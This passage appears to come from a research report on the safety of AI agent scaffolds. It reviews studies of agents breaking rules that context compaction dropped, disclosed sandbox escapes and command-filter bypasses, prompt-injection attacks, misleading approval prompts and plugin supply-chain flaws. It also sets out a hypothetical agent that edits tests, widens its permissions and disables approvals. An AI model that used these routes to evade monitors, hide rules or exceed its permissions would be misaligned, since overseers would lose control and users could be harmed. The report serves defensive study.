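Some agents cheated in these runs, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. The cheating could even have caused the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. If the agent writes its own summaries, a misaligned model could also leave out a rule on purpose, and a monitor that reads only the compacted history would have no evidence that the rule had existed. The summariser is therefore part of the trusted computing base for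 any rule that exists only in the context.

### What do agents do once a rule is gone?

A lost rule causes harm only if the agent later does something the rule would have prevented. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in a simulated workplace, using five models and 16 kinds of work, from sorting email to restoring a database. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish or stop safely without breaking a rule. The researchers varied whether the scaffold's summary kept the rules, whether a forbidden action was available, and whether the agent was under pressure to finish. They counted a violation only if a forbidden action took effect.

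In the first 1,200 runs, covering six kinds of work, violations were common only when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55% |

Pressure mattered less. When the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, it raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models broke the rules slightly less often under pressure.

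The team then tried ten other kinds of work, always with pressure and a forbidden action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none of the 250 runs when the full rules stayed in context. Without the rules, the violation rate ranged from 30% for Tencent's hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax M2.7.

A final comparison tested whether violations came from compaction itself or from the loss of rules. In four of the ten kinds of work, the violation rate stayed at 0% when a summary kept the rules but reached 87% when it left them out. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live service, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary without the rules kept the goal and the version to restore but omitted the need for approval, and the agent restored the version without it.

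For the 87% figure, Ying and colleagues chose the four kinds of work that had produced the most violations, so 62% is a better summary of all ten. They also removed the rules deliberately, so neither figure measures how often real compaction leads to a violation. An agent that has never seen a rule isn't disobeying it, so these rates mostly reflect what the models do by default when an unauthorised action would help them finish.

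In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let models write the summaries and then observed what the agents did. Each of the nine tasks began with a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company. Chen tested seven models, running 27 sessions per model under each condition.

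No agent broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when the rule was never stated. The rate after compaction was 0% for GLM-5.1, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was higher after compaction (16 sessions) than when the rule was never stated (10 sessions, or 37%). Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but this difference could easily be chance.

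Chen also used a majority vote of three judge models to determine whether each summary kept the rule. The rule survived in 18 of 81 compacted sessions, and agents broke it in none of those 18. When the summary had dropped the rule, they broke it 40% of the time. The judges often disagreed about individual summaries, but the large difference supports the explanation that agents broke rules because they could no longer see them.

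In another test, Chen swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% when it used GLM's. Each combination had only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent's model.

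Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break general norms because of their training, but they can learn a particular company's spending limit only from the context.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the scaffold put the rule. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved. It increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 points when it was a policy returned by a tool. The test covered three models and five company policies.

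Chen made the summaries very short, which probably raised the violation rates. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of surviving rules from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%. But the problem also appeared with components from existing agent frameworks. With DeepSeek as the agent, violations reached 95% with the summariser from LangMem, a memory toolkit, and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages. Each result comes from 20 sessions.

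### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Most agent benchmarks score the finished work, which may be just as good after the agent has forgotten a rule. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. At the lowest threshold, the OpenAI models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. Its score on ProgramBench stayed about the same, even though its summaries there omitted nearly all the rules.

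An agent on these benchmarks can recover most of what it forgets because the goal stays the same, no user adds instructions midway, and the work is saved on disk. It can see from a half-written program what it is building, but it can't learn from the files that the internet is off limits.

Safety benchmarks can miss the problem for other reasons. Chen notes that they tend to test general norms that models refuse to break anyway, and Ying and colleagues observe that they concentrate on malicious instructions and hostile environments. A short test may never trigger compaction. A better test would state an ordinary company rule early, force several compactions and then give the agent a reason to break it. The test would record whether the rule survived and what the agent did, since some models act safely even when the rule is lost.

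### Keeping the rules in view

The simplest fix is pinning, in which the scaffold stores the rules separately and reinserts their exact wording after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, a tiny part of a long context. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

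A scaffold can easily pin a rule that an operator wrote in advance. An instruction like Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is harder to pin because it appeared in the middle of an ordinary request, so the scaffold first has to recognise it as a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that uses a model to label each line and leaves those labelled as rules or procedures unchanged. It preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds, compared with 10% for ordinary compaction. If the protected text does not fit, the system raises a warning instead of silently cutting the text.

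Any rule that the labelling step misses loses this protection. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids certain prescriptions but is phrased as a fact. A straightforward classifier recognised only 62% of rules phrased this way. Asking whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%, although this question worked slightly less well on rules phrased as commands.

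Preserving policy text better does not always change what an agent does. In 200 simulated medical cases, agents using the new system made the right decision 97% of the time, compared with 92.5% after ordinary compaction by Sonnet. But agents given a shortened policy text were right 98% of the time, which was not statistically different from the new system. Tests therefore need to measure what agents do as well as what text survives.

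In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from its full history while a second process summarizes it. A judge model then compares the summary with the agent's latest steps, and the system repairs the summary if it has lost something those steps relied on. This improved task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. The check is less suited to safety rules because it covers only a few steps. If the agent isn't yet considering deleting emails, those steps may not reflect a ban on deleting them, and the judge could miss that the summary dropped it.

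Pinned rules also have to change sometimes. Once Yue had approved a list of deletions, the scaffold would have needed to verify that the approval came from her and not from the text of an email, and then lift her ban for the emails on the list. Chen found that pinned rules could fail when later text in the context falsely claimed the operator's authority, and that stronger wording only partly helped. The proposed remedy is a separate channel for the operator's changes, which text in the context cannot imitate.

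Agents can still break a rule that remains in their context. In the first experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents with all their rules intact took an available forbidden action in 28 of 300 runs. Pinning a rule prevents only the violations that occur because the rule was lost from context, so a rule that must always hold needs enforcement outside the model.

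## What do the disclosed flaws in agent software have in common?

Enforcement outside the model helps only if the enforcing code works. During 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in the enforcing code of many popular coding agents. In each case, the developers relied on an assumption about another program or the user, but the scaffold did not ensure that the assumption held. For example, they assumed that only trusted software would connect to an internal service, or that users would read what they approved.

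The researchers demonstrated these flaws in controlled tests, and none of their reports describes harm to a real user. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to present their findings as broadly as possible. Some of the headline claims are narrower than they first appear, but vendors have accepted most of the flaws as real and fixed many of them.

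### When the check and the shell read a command differently

Coding agents do much of their work by passing commands to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many scaffolds first compare the text of each command with a list of dangerous patterns. But the shell rewrites that text before acting on it, for example by removing quotation marks and filling in stored values. So a command that matches nothing on the list can still become one that deletes files.

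Security specialists have known about this mismatch for decades. Ben Simon (2026), in *GuardFall*, tested whether eleven popular open-source agents allow for it, and found a way to run destructive commands in ten of them. The ten fall into four quite different groups:

| What stands between the model and the shell | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A list of patterns, compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Almost everything got through, including 16 of 16 test commands in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
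| A check that first splits the command roughly as a shell would | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 got through in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
| Only the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is off |
| A disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Safe by default, but no protection in a "local" mode that runs commands directly on the computer |

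Only the five agents in the first two rows have a check that misclassifies commands. The other five fail because someone has switched off the protection they normally rely on. "Ten of eleven" is therefore a fair count of the agents that can be unsafe in some common configuration, but it overstates how many have a faulty check.

These flaws cause damage only if the model writes a destructive command and no person reviews it before it runs. In the live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to run a destructive command when asked outright, but wrote it when a project file presented it as a routine build step. Running commands without review is common in automated build systems, where an approval prompt would leave the job waiting forever. With Aider, a hostile project could include a settings file that turned on automatic execution.

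The eleventh agent, Continue, splits each command as the shell would before checking it. It also checks commands nested inside other commands, and asks the user for approval when it can't determine what the shell will turn the text into. None of 21 disguised commands got past it without a request for approval. Continue can still miss certain nested commands and some less common ways to destroy a file.

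Because of this caution, Continue asks about many harmless commands, and frequent interruptions lead people to switch approvals off. When Ben Simon used the automatic mode of Continue's command-line version, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The other six stayed blocked because they matched a short list of actions forbidden in every mode.

*GuardFall* recommends Continue's method to the other projects and lists no fixes they have made. A sandbox also avoids the problem. In one test, SWE-agent ran a command to delete everything inside its default container, and the host computer's files were untouched.

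### Files from inside the sandbox that run outside it

A sandbox limits the agent's own processes, but other programs on the computer read the files the agent writes. A code editor, for instance, has helpers that scan the project's version history, start its routine tasks and look for its copy of Python. These helpers often run outside the sandbox, and some of the project files they read specify which programs to start. The developers of these tools assumed that a person had written and reviewed those files.

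Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways around the restrictions of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a coding tool from Google. All three work at the security company Pillar. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the trick as writing a file that a trusted program outside later runs. Only the first four flaws in this table fit that description:

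| Product | Boundary that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An unsandboxed Python helper ran a program file that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | Path-based rules missed some version-control settings, and an unsandboxed helper acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Project settings for automatic actions started commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
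| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its priority |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every operating-system feature that its rules did not forbid | Google accepted the report but lowered its priority |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker, a privileged service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
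| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands approved a command by its name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |

The last flaw resembles those in *GuardFall*. The command's name suggested that it only displayed information, but its options could make it do more. The Docker flaw is a failure of complete mediation, because the sandbox blocked the agent from performing an action but a service outside the sandbox would perform it on request.

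Google lowered the priority of both Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing planted instructions. Google's judgement is reasonable for outside attackers, but a misaligned model already has permission to write project files and would not need to deceive anyone first.

These escapes are also hard for a monitor to notice. A monitor that reads the agent's tool calls would see an ordinary edit to a project file. The editor starts the harmful program later, and that program may never appear in the agent's log. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files an agent wrote and which outside programs then acted on them, as their company's product does. To prevent the escapes, they recommend requiring approval before an agent changes a file that can start a program, running the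 editor's helpers under the same restrictions as the agent, and blocking access to privileged services unless a task needs them.

### Control interfaces left open

Many scaffolds consist of several programs that send requests to one another. If one of these programs can start software or run tools, anyone who can send it a request can do much of what the agent can do. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 describe programs of this kind that accepted requests from strangers.

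Microsoft (2026) found the first, which it named AutoJack, in its own AutoGen Studio, an open-source tool for building experimental agents. The interface used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Three mistakes combined:

- The interface accepted only connections that appeared to come from the same computer. This keeps out a hostile page in a person's browser, but an agent's browser also runs on that computer and could pass the test.
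- The general login check skipped the interface, because the developers expected the interface to do its own check. They never added one.
- The interface started whatever program a request named, with no list of permitted programs.

If an agent on that computer opened a hostile web page, code in the page could therefore run any program under the developer's account. Each mistake is minor on its own. The second is easy to miss in a review because a developer who turned on login for AutoGen Studio would have seen the login working everywhere else.

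The maintainers now put the interface behind the login check and choose the program on the server, where a connection request cannot change it. No released package contained the interface, so the flaw affected only the few people who built the software from its development version during a short period. Microsoft also advises running the agent's browser under a separate account or in a container, which would limit the damage from similar mistakes elsewhere.

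The second flaw, RufRoot, was in Ruflo, a released open-source platform that coordinates groups of agents and works with Claude Code and Codex. The agents' tool calls all go through one central program. The security firm Noma Labs found that the default setup left this program open to the network without a login, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*. Anyone who could reach the program could use its 233 tools, one of which ran shell commands.

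According to NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could run commands in the program's container, read the secret keys that Ruflo used to pay for AI models, and plant false entries in the store from which its agents learn. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the flaw's record in the public CVE catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. A note that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to the record on July 9, 2026 lists no exploitation. The record appeared that same day, so the note does not cover later attacks.

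The score describes what could happen to an installation that an attacker can reach. Mote's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* notes that firewalls and other network settings determined whether outsiders could reach a given copy of Ruflo. The public records do not show how many copies were exposed.

By default, version 3.16.3 accepts connections only from the same computer, and it requires a login if the operator opens it to the network. AutoJack shows that the first change alone would not be enough, because an agent that browses the web may already be on the same computer. The update also restricts which web pages can connect and turns off the shell command tool by default.

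Installing the update does not undo an earlier attack. Ruflo's maintainers warn that false entries stay in the agents' memory until someone finds and removes them, and operators also have to replace any stolen keys. Mote adds that the entries can be hard to find because an agent may have summarised or copied them. A scaffold that feeds its memory back into later prompts could keep passing an attacker's text to the model long after the interface was closed.

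### Approval prompts that protect little

An approval prompt protects the user only if it appears before the action and describes that action correctly. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes failures of both kinds in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf.

In the tests, a hostile project contained a link disguised as an ordinary settings file. When the agent edited it, the change went to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Cursor and Antigravity showed only the harmless name in their confirmation prompts. Amazon Q and Windsurf made the change, then offered to undo it, and Augment never asked for confirmation. The change could give whoever prepared the project lasting access to the developer's computer.

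Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published it. The remedy is simple in principle. The scaffold should follow the link before asking for approval, show the real destination, and write nothing until the user agrees.

Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the case fell outside Claude Code's threat model because the user had confirmed trust in the project folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz seems right about the prompt. Someone who trusts a project may still want to know that an edit is about to change a file outside it. If trusting the project were enough, there would be little reason to ask about individual edits.

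The facts are also in dispute. Anthropic later said it had added a warning about such links to Claude Code in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onward show a warning.

In some of these tests, Claude Code's written reasoning identified the file's real target, but the prompt shown to the user left it out. The user was therefore deciding with less information than the scaffold already had. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught the mismatch, but one that saw only the prompt would have been misled along with the user.

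Even an accurate permission prompt offers little protection if people approve it without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure alone does not prove fatigue, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

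A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

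An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also in a practice environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. These factors don't easily explain such a large gap, but the automated check still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

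Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that human review is more useful when a scaffold prompts users rarely and about larger decisions.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. If people use other agents the same way, the unattended operation that *GuardFall* requires is common.

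### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares eleven earlier attacks with its five security principles. The attacks are researchers' demonstrations against real products, mostly from 2024 and 2025. According to the paper's summary table, all eleven broke secure information flow. The right-hand column here shows what else each one broke:

| Target or attack | What went wrong | Other principles broken |
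|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with hidden instructions led Copilot to place private data in a link, which the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | A web page led the agent to make its files public on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (leaked secrets) | Planted instructions led the agent to send passwords and keys to an attacker | Least privilege |
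| Cursor | A planted work ticket led the agent to leak keys from the developer's computer | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A network command that needed no approval could carry secrets out | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent that operates a computer to run a hostile command | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document planted instructions in long-term memory, and the app then leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
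| Amp | The agent changed its own security settings and could then run unauthorised commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led the chatbot to run code that stole the user's login | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The model's output contained hidden control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in account to an attacker's page | Human weak link |

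The table lists 11 attacks under secure information flow, six under least privilege, three under complete mediation, and two each under tamper resistance and the human weak link. These counts are inexact because the paper's discussion adds least privilege to the attack on ChatGPT's memory, and both complete mediation and tamper resistance to the one on Cursor. Including these additions would raise least privilege to seven, complete mediation to four and tamper resistance to three.

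The score of eleven out of eleven partly reflects how the paper chose its cases. The paper focuses on attackers who plant text where an agent will read it, and such attackers usually want to steal something. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog the paper lists as an affiliation. The table is good evidence that stolen data can leave an agent by many routes, but it can't show which kind of flaw is most common in scaffolds generally.

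By contrast, most of the disclosures from 2026 involve a check that covered one route to an action but left another open, which breaks complete mediation. The open routes included a disguised command, an editor's helper program and an interface that skips the login check. Like the eleven attacks, these disclosures are not a random sample, and the difference may only mean that more researchers had begun to look at sandboxes and permission checks.

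The fix for some attacks is clear. Amp should have prevented its agent from changing the settings file without human approval. Other attacks are harder to prevent because the right limit depends on the task. Devin sometimes needs to show its work online, so a complete ban would remove a useful function. The paper proposes limiting by default what the agent can publish, but offers no reliable way to work out the right permissions for each new request.

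### Which flaws would a better-behaved model have stopped?

All eleven attacks required the model to act on text that an attacker had planted, so a model that always ignored such text would have stopped them. Models already differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, such instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models with permission checks off, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in the result, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the choice of test cases alone.

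The attacks in *GuardFall* and the Pillar findings also worked only if the model wrote the harmful command or file. Whether a model does so can depend on small details. In one of Ben Simon's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a planted instruction and wrote a harmless command, but it wrote the destructive version when the same request looked like an official directive from a tool.

*GhostApproval* is a mixed case. Some agents identified the link's real target and edited it anyway, where a more careful model would have stopped or told the user. But an aligned agent could still have caused the damage if it had not checked where the link led.

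Good behaviour by the model would have helped much less against AutoJack. The agent only had to open a web page, which could be what the user had asked for, and code in the page carried out the rest of the attack. RufRoot involved no decision by a model, because the attacker sent requests directly to the program that ran the tools. Only a change to the scaffold could have fixed either flaw.

The most worrying flaws for AI control are those where a well-behaved model would have stopped the attack. A misaligned model would not need a planted instruction to disguise a command or write a file for the editor to run. It could also use an open interface if its sandbox let it connect to one. Approval prompts would be a weak barrier in a long session, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command after the first fifty prompts.

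## Who can change a scaffold after it has been checked, and would anyone know?

A security review applies to one version of a scaffold, with one set of tools and settings. The vendor can change that combination afterwards through updates, outside developers through plugins and tool servers, the operator through settings, and the agent through files it is allowed to edit. Vendors fixed many of the flaws disclosed in 2026 by releasing updates, and each update gave users code that no earlier review had covered.

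### Updates from the vendor

Users often learn little from release notes about how an update affects security. On August 5, 2026, OpenAI released version 0.146.1 of Codex CLI with a one-line note about safer automatic reviews and more visible permission changes. According to the blog post *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026), that line covered six code changes, which together tightened the isolation of agents more than any release since Codex introduced permission profiles. Users were probably safer, but they couldn't tell from the note how much the isolation had changed. A vendor could publish an equally brief note for a change that weakened it.

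Some vendors don't mention a fix at all. OpenCode patched a critical flaw without telling its users, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*. The flaw allowed remote code execution (RCE), so an attacker could run programs on someone else's computer. Researchers at Pillar warned that people with older versions did not know they were at risk. A detailed description of a flaw can help attackers, so vendors have some reason to delay publishing one, but they can still tell users that an update is urgent.

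An operator could refuse updates and keep the version that passed review. This prevents unexpected changes but also preserves every flaw the review missed. Accepting updates automatically brings in fixes along with changes that nobody on the operator's side has examined. The choice is especially hard when the operator can't tell from the release notes which updates matter.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is an add-on package for an agent. It may contain instructions, programs or connections to outside tools, and it usually has the same access to files and company systems as the person running the agent. Users install plugins from marketplaces, which list where to download each one.

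A plugin's author can change it after a marketplace or company has reviewed it. To guard against this, the catalogue can pin the plugin by recording an identifier for the exact version that passed review. The agent should then install only that version.

In September 2026, the company Air Security disclosed that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never confirmed that the code they installed matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a normal installation of the reviewed version. That code would run with the user's access. *Plugin4Shell*, the company's own account, calls the flaw "zero-click" because the user only needs to have a plugin installed.

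The fix is a single check, which *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes as examining the installed code and stopping unless it matches the pin. The agent has to make this check because it uses the pin to install the code. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by restricting where plugins are stored, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

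Air Security found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on June 17 | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added the check and listed it in the release notes; Air Security verified it on August 12 | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by September 21 | None reported |
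| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not fix the flaw because it is retiring the product | None planned |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared this account with the vendors' own pages on September 27. The notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 listed nine changes, none of them about checking pins. Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Copilot. As of September 18, the flaw had no entry in the public CVE catalogue, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Two of the vendors had already fixed the flaw, but a company that relied on those sources to decide when to update would not have learned of the fixes.

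Air Security sells protection for plugins, and some of its claims are too broad. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents, but in 2025 security researchers had already described tools that change after approval. The "millions of agents affected" in its headline are agents that had the flaw, not agents known to have been attacked. The attack also works only if the attacker controls the repository of a plugin that the victim uses.

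But gaining that control may not be very difficult. Digital Matters lists three ways it could happen: the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals the author's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR's earlier research reported the hijacking of 925 skills (files of instructions for agents) through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Pinning was supposed to prevent this kind of substitution.

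The flaw also matters for AI control because an agent that maintains a company's internal plugins may control the repository from which other agents install them. If that agent is misaligned, it could replace code that people have already reviewed, and they would wrongly believe that the pin had kept the code unchanged.

### Tools that change after approval

Even a working pin covers only the plugin's files. Many plugins connect the agent to a tool server, a program that offers tools and often runs on someone else's computer. Red Hat (2026) points out that the server's owner can change what it returns without changing the plugin, so the change gets no code review. The tool then behaves differently even though the agent's files still match the approved ones.

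Gertler and colleagues describe a "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after vetting but keeps the trust it received. A scaffold could partly guard against this by saving the tool's description when a person approves the tool, then requesting approval again if the description changes. This check would miss a server that changed what the tool does without changing its description.

Agent Plugins 1.0, a new industry standard that lets developers package a plugin once for use in several agents, leaves much of this problem unsolved. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cursor's maker Anysphere and the software company Vercel published it on August 6, 2026 (*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, 2026). According to a blog post also titled *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026), the standard provides no way to verify a plugin's author, does not require a sandbox for the plugin's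 programs and defines no common format for audit logs. Individual products can add these protections, but an operator can't assume that a plugin well protected in one agent will be well protected in another.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. Liu describes the March 2026 compromise of axios, a software package with about 100 million downloads a week. An attacker took over a maintainer's account and released versions that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer. Coding agents routinely install packages like this, often on automated build systems that serve many projects. Liu observes that an agent won't read the list of changes the way a human developer might.

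### Settings that the operator controls

The operator, whether an individual developer or a company's administrators, can turn off approval prompts, connect a new tool or widen the sandbox without altering the vendor's code. Two people can therefore run the same reviewed version with very different protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, which suggests that such changes are common.

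Central controls make such differences easier to limit and see. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* described new options for companies that use Copilot. One lets administrators require that skills, tool servers and other customisations come through plugins. Another sends records of agent activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. A feature that scans for passwords and keys is off by default, so operators have to turn it on.

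The plugin requirement gives administrators fewer routes to watch, but it makes plugin checks more important. If Copilot still does not confirm which version of a plugin it has installed, a company could end up sending every customisation through plugins whose version pins it cannot trust. Administrators would need to confirm that Microsoft has fixed Plugin4Shell before relying on those pins.

### Agents that edit their own scaffold

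Agents can also change the software that controls them. Many are allowed to edit the notes and skills that later sessions load as instructions. Planted text can persist there, as it could in Ruflo's memory, and Liu warns that it is hard to detect because it looks like legitimate knowledge. Liu suggests logging every write to memory, having a responsible person review changes to skills, and periodically comparing stored memory with a trusted copy.

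Some agents go further and write the scaffold's code. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now write parts of their own scaffold code and configuration, but do not estimate how much. They also cite a benchmark that tests whether models can build and improve their own scaffolds. A team at OpenAI built a product of roughly a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. This shows how much code agents can write, but because the product was not a scaffold, it does not show how much of a typical scaffold they have written.

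Gertler and colleagues distinguish these edits by their effects. Changing the information an agent retrieves affects the model's input, and changing a test affects how others judge its work. Adding a tool or widening a permission affects what the agent can do and where. Treating all these edits alike as "self-improvement" would be a mistake because it would ignore these differences.

A series of small edits can remove protections that no single edit would. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation", where the "envelope" is the scaffold around the model. In their example, an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write data, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. These edits leave the checks weaker and give the agent more authority, but someone reviewing any one of them might not see the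 full loss of control.

A reviewer who looks at each edit separately could miss a pattern across edits. Gertler and colleagues propose detecting it by comparing the recorded changes with independent observations of the scaffold's state. The comparison could reveal an unauthorised change, an edit to a part meant to stay fixed, a change missing from the record, or total change above a set limit.

The concept describes a way that scaffolds could fail, but Gertler and colleagues do not measure how often it happens. Their closest real case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during cybersecurity evaluations. They call it only a partial instance of the concept. The evidence they cite shows that agents made some recorded commands differ from the ones that ran, but it does not show that the agents successfully manipulated the evaluator or improved themselves.

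### A record of each version and run

A product's version number would not reveal most of these changes, so Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record for scaffolds. It has five parts:

- what the vendor released;
- which parts may change, and who may change them;
- the configuration at the start of a run;
- every material change during the run;
- the configuration and outcome at the end.

A change is material if it alters the model, any of the scaffold's eight components, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. For each material change, the record gives the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it was in effect and whether anyone reversed it. It does not have to include every model output or tool call.

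Suppose the agent that repairs the date code publishes a faulty change to the company's shared repository, although the company's rules require a person to approve publication. The vendor's version number is the same as when the company reviewed the scaffold. An investigator with the full record might find this:

| Part of the record | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Release | The whole test suite must pass; publishing requires approval |
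| Changeable parts | The agent may edit project notes; only an administrator may change tests, tools or approval rules |
| Start of run, 10:00 | Same settings as the release |
| Change at 10:14 | The agent edits the final check to accept one failing test; no authorisation |
| Change at 10:31 | The agent gives a new tool write access to the shared repository; no authorisation |
| Change at 10:52 | The agent turns off approval for that tool; no authorisation |
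| End of run, 11:00 | All three changes remain in effect; the faulty code is in the shared repository |

The investigator could see that the protections were in place when the run started and that the agent removed them in under an hour. The record also shows that the written policy was sound but the scaffold did not enforce it, because the agent could change settings reserved for an administrator. The company would know to close that gap and to check what else the tool published after 10:52. With only the release record, the investigator might wrongly conclude that a person had approved the change.

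Existing products do not produce such a record automatically. Gertler and colleagues compiled a sample entry from Claude Code's public documentation and concluded that its logs, file changes and permission events would allow only a partial reconstruction. They also propose recording more than a software bill of materials does, a document that lists a program's components, because a scaffold can change while it is running.

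### What the record cannot do

The record would not have stopped the agent in this example. Gertler and colleagues state that nothing in their proposal makes the record self-enforcing. It can show which controls were in force when something failed, but preventing the failure would have required a scaffold that blocked the unauthorised changes.

An agent may also be able to falsify the record. If the scaffold reports its own changes, an agent that can turn off an approval requirement may be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want events stored in an append-only log that the agent cannot write to. Such a log could still miss events or record a command other than the one that ran. They recommend recording each change where it takes effect, checking the log for gaps and regularly comparing it with an independent observation of the scaffold. The record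 should also list anything that nobody can observe.

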